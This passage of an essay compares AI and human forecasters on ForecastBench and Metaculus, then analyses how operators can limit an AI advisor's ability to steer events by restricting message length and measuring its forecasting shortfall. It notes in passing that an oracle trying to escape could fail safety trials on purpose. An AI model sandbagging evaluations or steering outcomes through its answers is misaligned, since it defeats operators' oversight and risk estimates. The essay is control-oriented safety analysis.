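The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with later AI forecasts on other questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their usual method depends on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

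The resolved questions also tend to have short horizons. Good Judgment made this point in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, written when superforecasters still led on both types of question.

AI systems may also do well on market questions by copying the market. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench's entrants with a forecaster that repeats the price. Of the 527 entrants up to 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for testing so many at once. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. We can therefore learn little from a tie between them about how much either knows beyond what the price already reflects.

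The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments for bots with a more recent human baseline. Its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Both give probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes, numbers or one of several options, and the questions resolve within months. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May.

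The table gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of Pros. A negative number means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
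| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass the human Pros by mid-2027, and by summer the teams were nearly level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Pros still took the top four places in a ranking of individual people and bots. They held six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026, between the reports on these two tournaments. AI systems also finished second and fifth. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winning developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars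 on his system. But the cup's questions extend only about four months ahead, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since a tie is not a large advantage. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The speed at which the bots caught up gives some support to "soon" for forecasting. In persuasion, the AI system beat expert debaters, but mainly by making more claims, and participants weren't asked to act against their own interests.

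A tie with the best people could mean that both are near the limit of what anyone can know, or that the bots will go on to surpass people. Some evidence suggests the bots can still improve. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the team of the top ten, so better methods still make a large difference. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI forecasters sometimes can't open web pages that people can read. It also describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The facts in these examples were already public, and more capable AI can remove this kind of ignorance.

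Trading profits also suggest that market prices are not the limit of forecasting accuracy. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of many traders are usually lucky as well as skilled. Nobody yet knows how close the forecasters are to the limit.

### Forecasting events and forecasting the effects of messages

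Most tournament questions aren't about what would happen after each possible message. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains how far AI forecasters are from answering such questions.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. About a year before the post, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

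Even an accurate conditional forecast may lead to bad advice. Suppose the friend texts "tunnel" mainly after a crash on the bridge, when traffic is heavy everywhere. A forecast based on his past texts will correctly predict that the commuter usually misses her train on days when he texts "tunnel". But "tunnel" may still give her the best chance of catching it on those days. To choose well, the friend needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen after each text he could send on the same morning.

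Causal forecasts are hard to check in real life because nobody can repeat the morning with a different text. The institute's researchers are trying to get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. The same method could measure steering. An experimenter would let an advisor choose one of 32 messages for a player, then reload the position and try the other 31. The player would also be an AI, so that it forgets earlier attempts. This would reveal the outcome map for one set of later dice rolls. Repeating the experiment with new rolls would show how much of the advisor's shortfall came from luck it couldn't have foreseen.

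AI forecasting hasn't been tested over long horizons. Tetlock's forecasts over 25 years came from people, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a similar study. A forecaster at the company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead.

Recent success on familiar questions may also be a poor guide to performance on unusual ones. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among several underestimates of AI progress and suggests that forecasts based on past rates may work badly for AI. An advisor that wants an unprecedented event may have the same difficulty ranking its messages.

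### Relying on the gap for safety

Suppose operators will accept at most a 1% chance of a disaster that a random message would cause one time in 10,000. Under the 2^k ceiling, they can allow six-bit messages, because 64 times the base rate is 0.64%, but not seven-bit messages, which would give 1.28%. But an advisor with ρ = 0.5 would cause the disaster only 0.90% of the time even with ten bits, which is about 3.5 bits short of the ten-bit ceiling. If the operators rely on this shortfall, g, they can allow ten-bit messages and choose among 1,024 answers instead of 64.

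The ceiling holds at any level of capability, but the limit on the disaster's probability also depends on the base rate, which the operators have to estimate. If they underestimate it by a factor of ten, they are off by 3.3 bits, almost as much as g. However, they can estimate the base rate without trusting the advisor, by drawing messages at random from a fixed list, and the base rate doesn't rise as the advisor becomes more capable.

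The number of bits g by which the advisor falls short depends on the target as well as the advisor, but in the next premise g is a property of the advisor alone.

| Ten-bit advisor and target | Steering in bits | g |
|---|---|---|
| 30 digits known, doubling map at step 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Same, step 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Same, step 30 | 0 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.5, one-in-10,000 target | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| ρ = 0.5, one-in-a-billion target | 8.8 | 1.2 |

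g can be zero for a near and predictable target, as it was for the two databases. It can also be small for a very rare target, because a message with an extreme effect tends to stand out even in noisy scores. Operators who want to prevent several kinds of harm have to use the smallest g among them, which may be for a harm they haven't tested or thought of.

Measuring g is difficult too. To show with 95% confidence that an advisor's chance of success is below 1%, operators would need about 300 independent trials with no successes. They can't run these trials with a real disaster, so they would have to use harmless targets, which may be harder to predict. An oracle trying to escape could also fail the trials on purpose.

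Even if the operators measured g correctly for every target, g could shrink as advisors improve. The ten-bit advisor would cause the disaster 2.9% of the time at ρ = 0.7 and 7.2% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The bots in the Metaculus tournaments went from far behind the Pros to nearly level with them in about a year. Their scores don't measure ρ, but they show how quickly an estimate of AI foresight can go out of date. A shortfall measured on single messages is also a poor guide to how an advisor would do if it could see the results and write again. With six-bit messages, the chance of disaster from a single message stays at or below 0.64% however capable the advisor becomes.

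One objection is that this caution sacrifices too much usefulness. No realistic advisor could use a ten-bit message to steer a storm three months away, yet the 2^k limit allows for a factor of 1,024. Operators who restrict every message as though the advisor could foresee everything give up useful answers to prevent harm that no advisor could plan.

This is a good reason not to treat the 2^k limit as a forecast, and it may justify longer messages where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed. Where a disaster is possible, the operators would have to show that the shortfall comes from randomness no advisor could foresee, and that no predictable route leads to the same harm. In the storm example, they might be able to show the first but not the second, if the harm they fear is a flooded city and someone could also cause it by leaving the floodgates open.

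People using the advisor could add randomness themselves. If each of ten yes-or-no answers has a 25% chance of being flipped, no advisor can make the disaster more than 58 times as likely as the best fixed set of answers would. But a six-bit message without flips gives almost the same guarantee. The flips also spoil useful answers, since all ten come through unchanged only 5.6% of the time.

A better way to allow longer messages is to lower the base rate. If the operators made the disaster 16 times less likely under a random message, the ceiling for ten bits would fall to 0.64%, the old ceiling for six bits. In the database case, the company could set a password automatically on every new server. Then neither recommendation would cause the leak, and the operators wouldn't have to estimate how well the advisor can predict a careless engineer.
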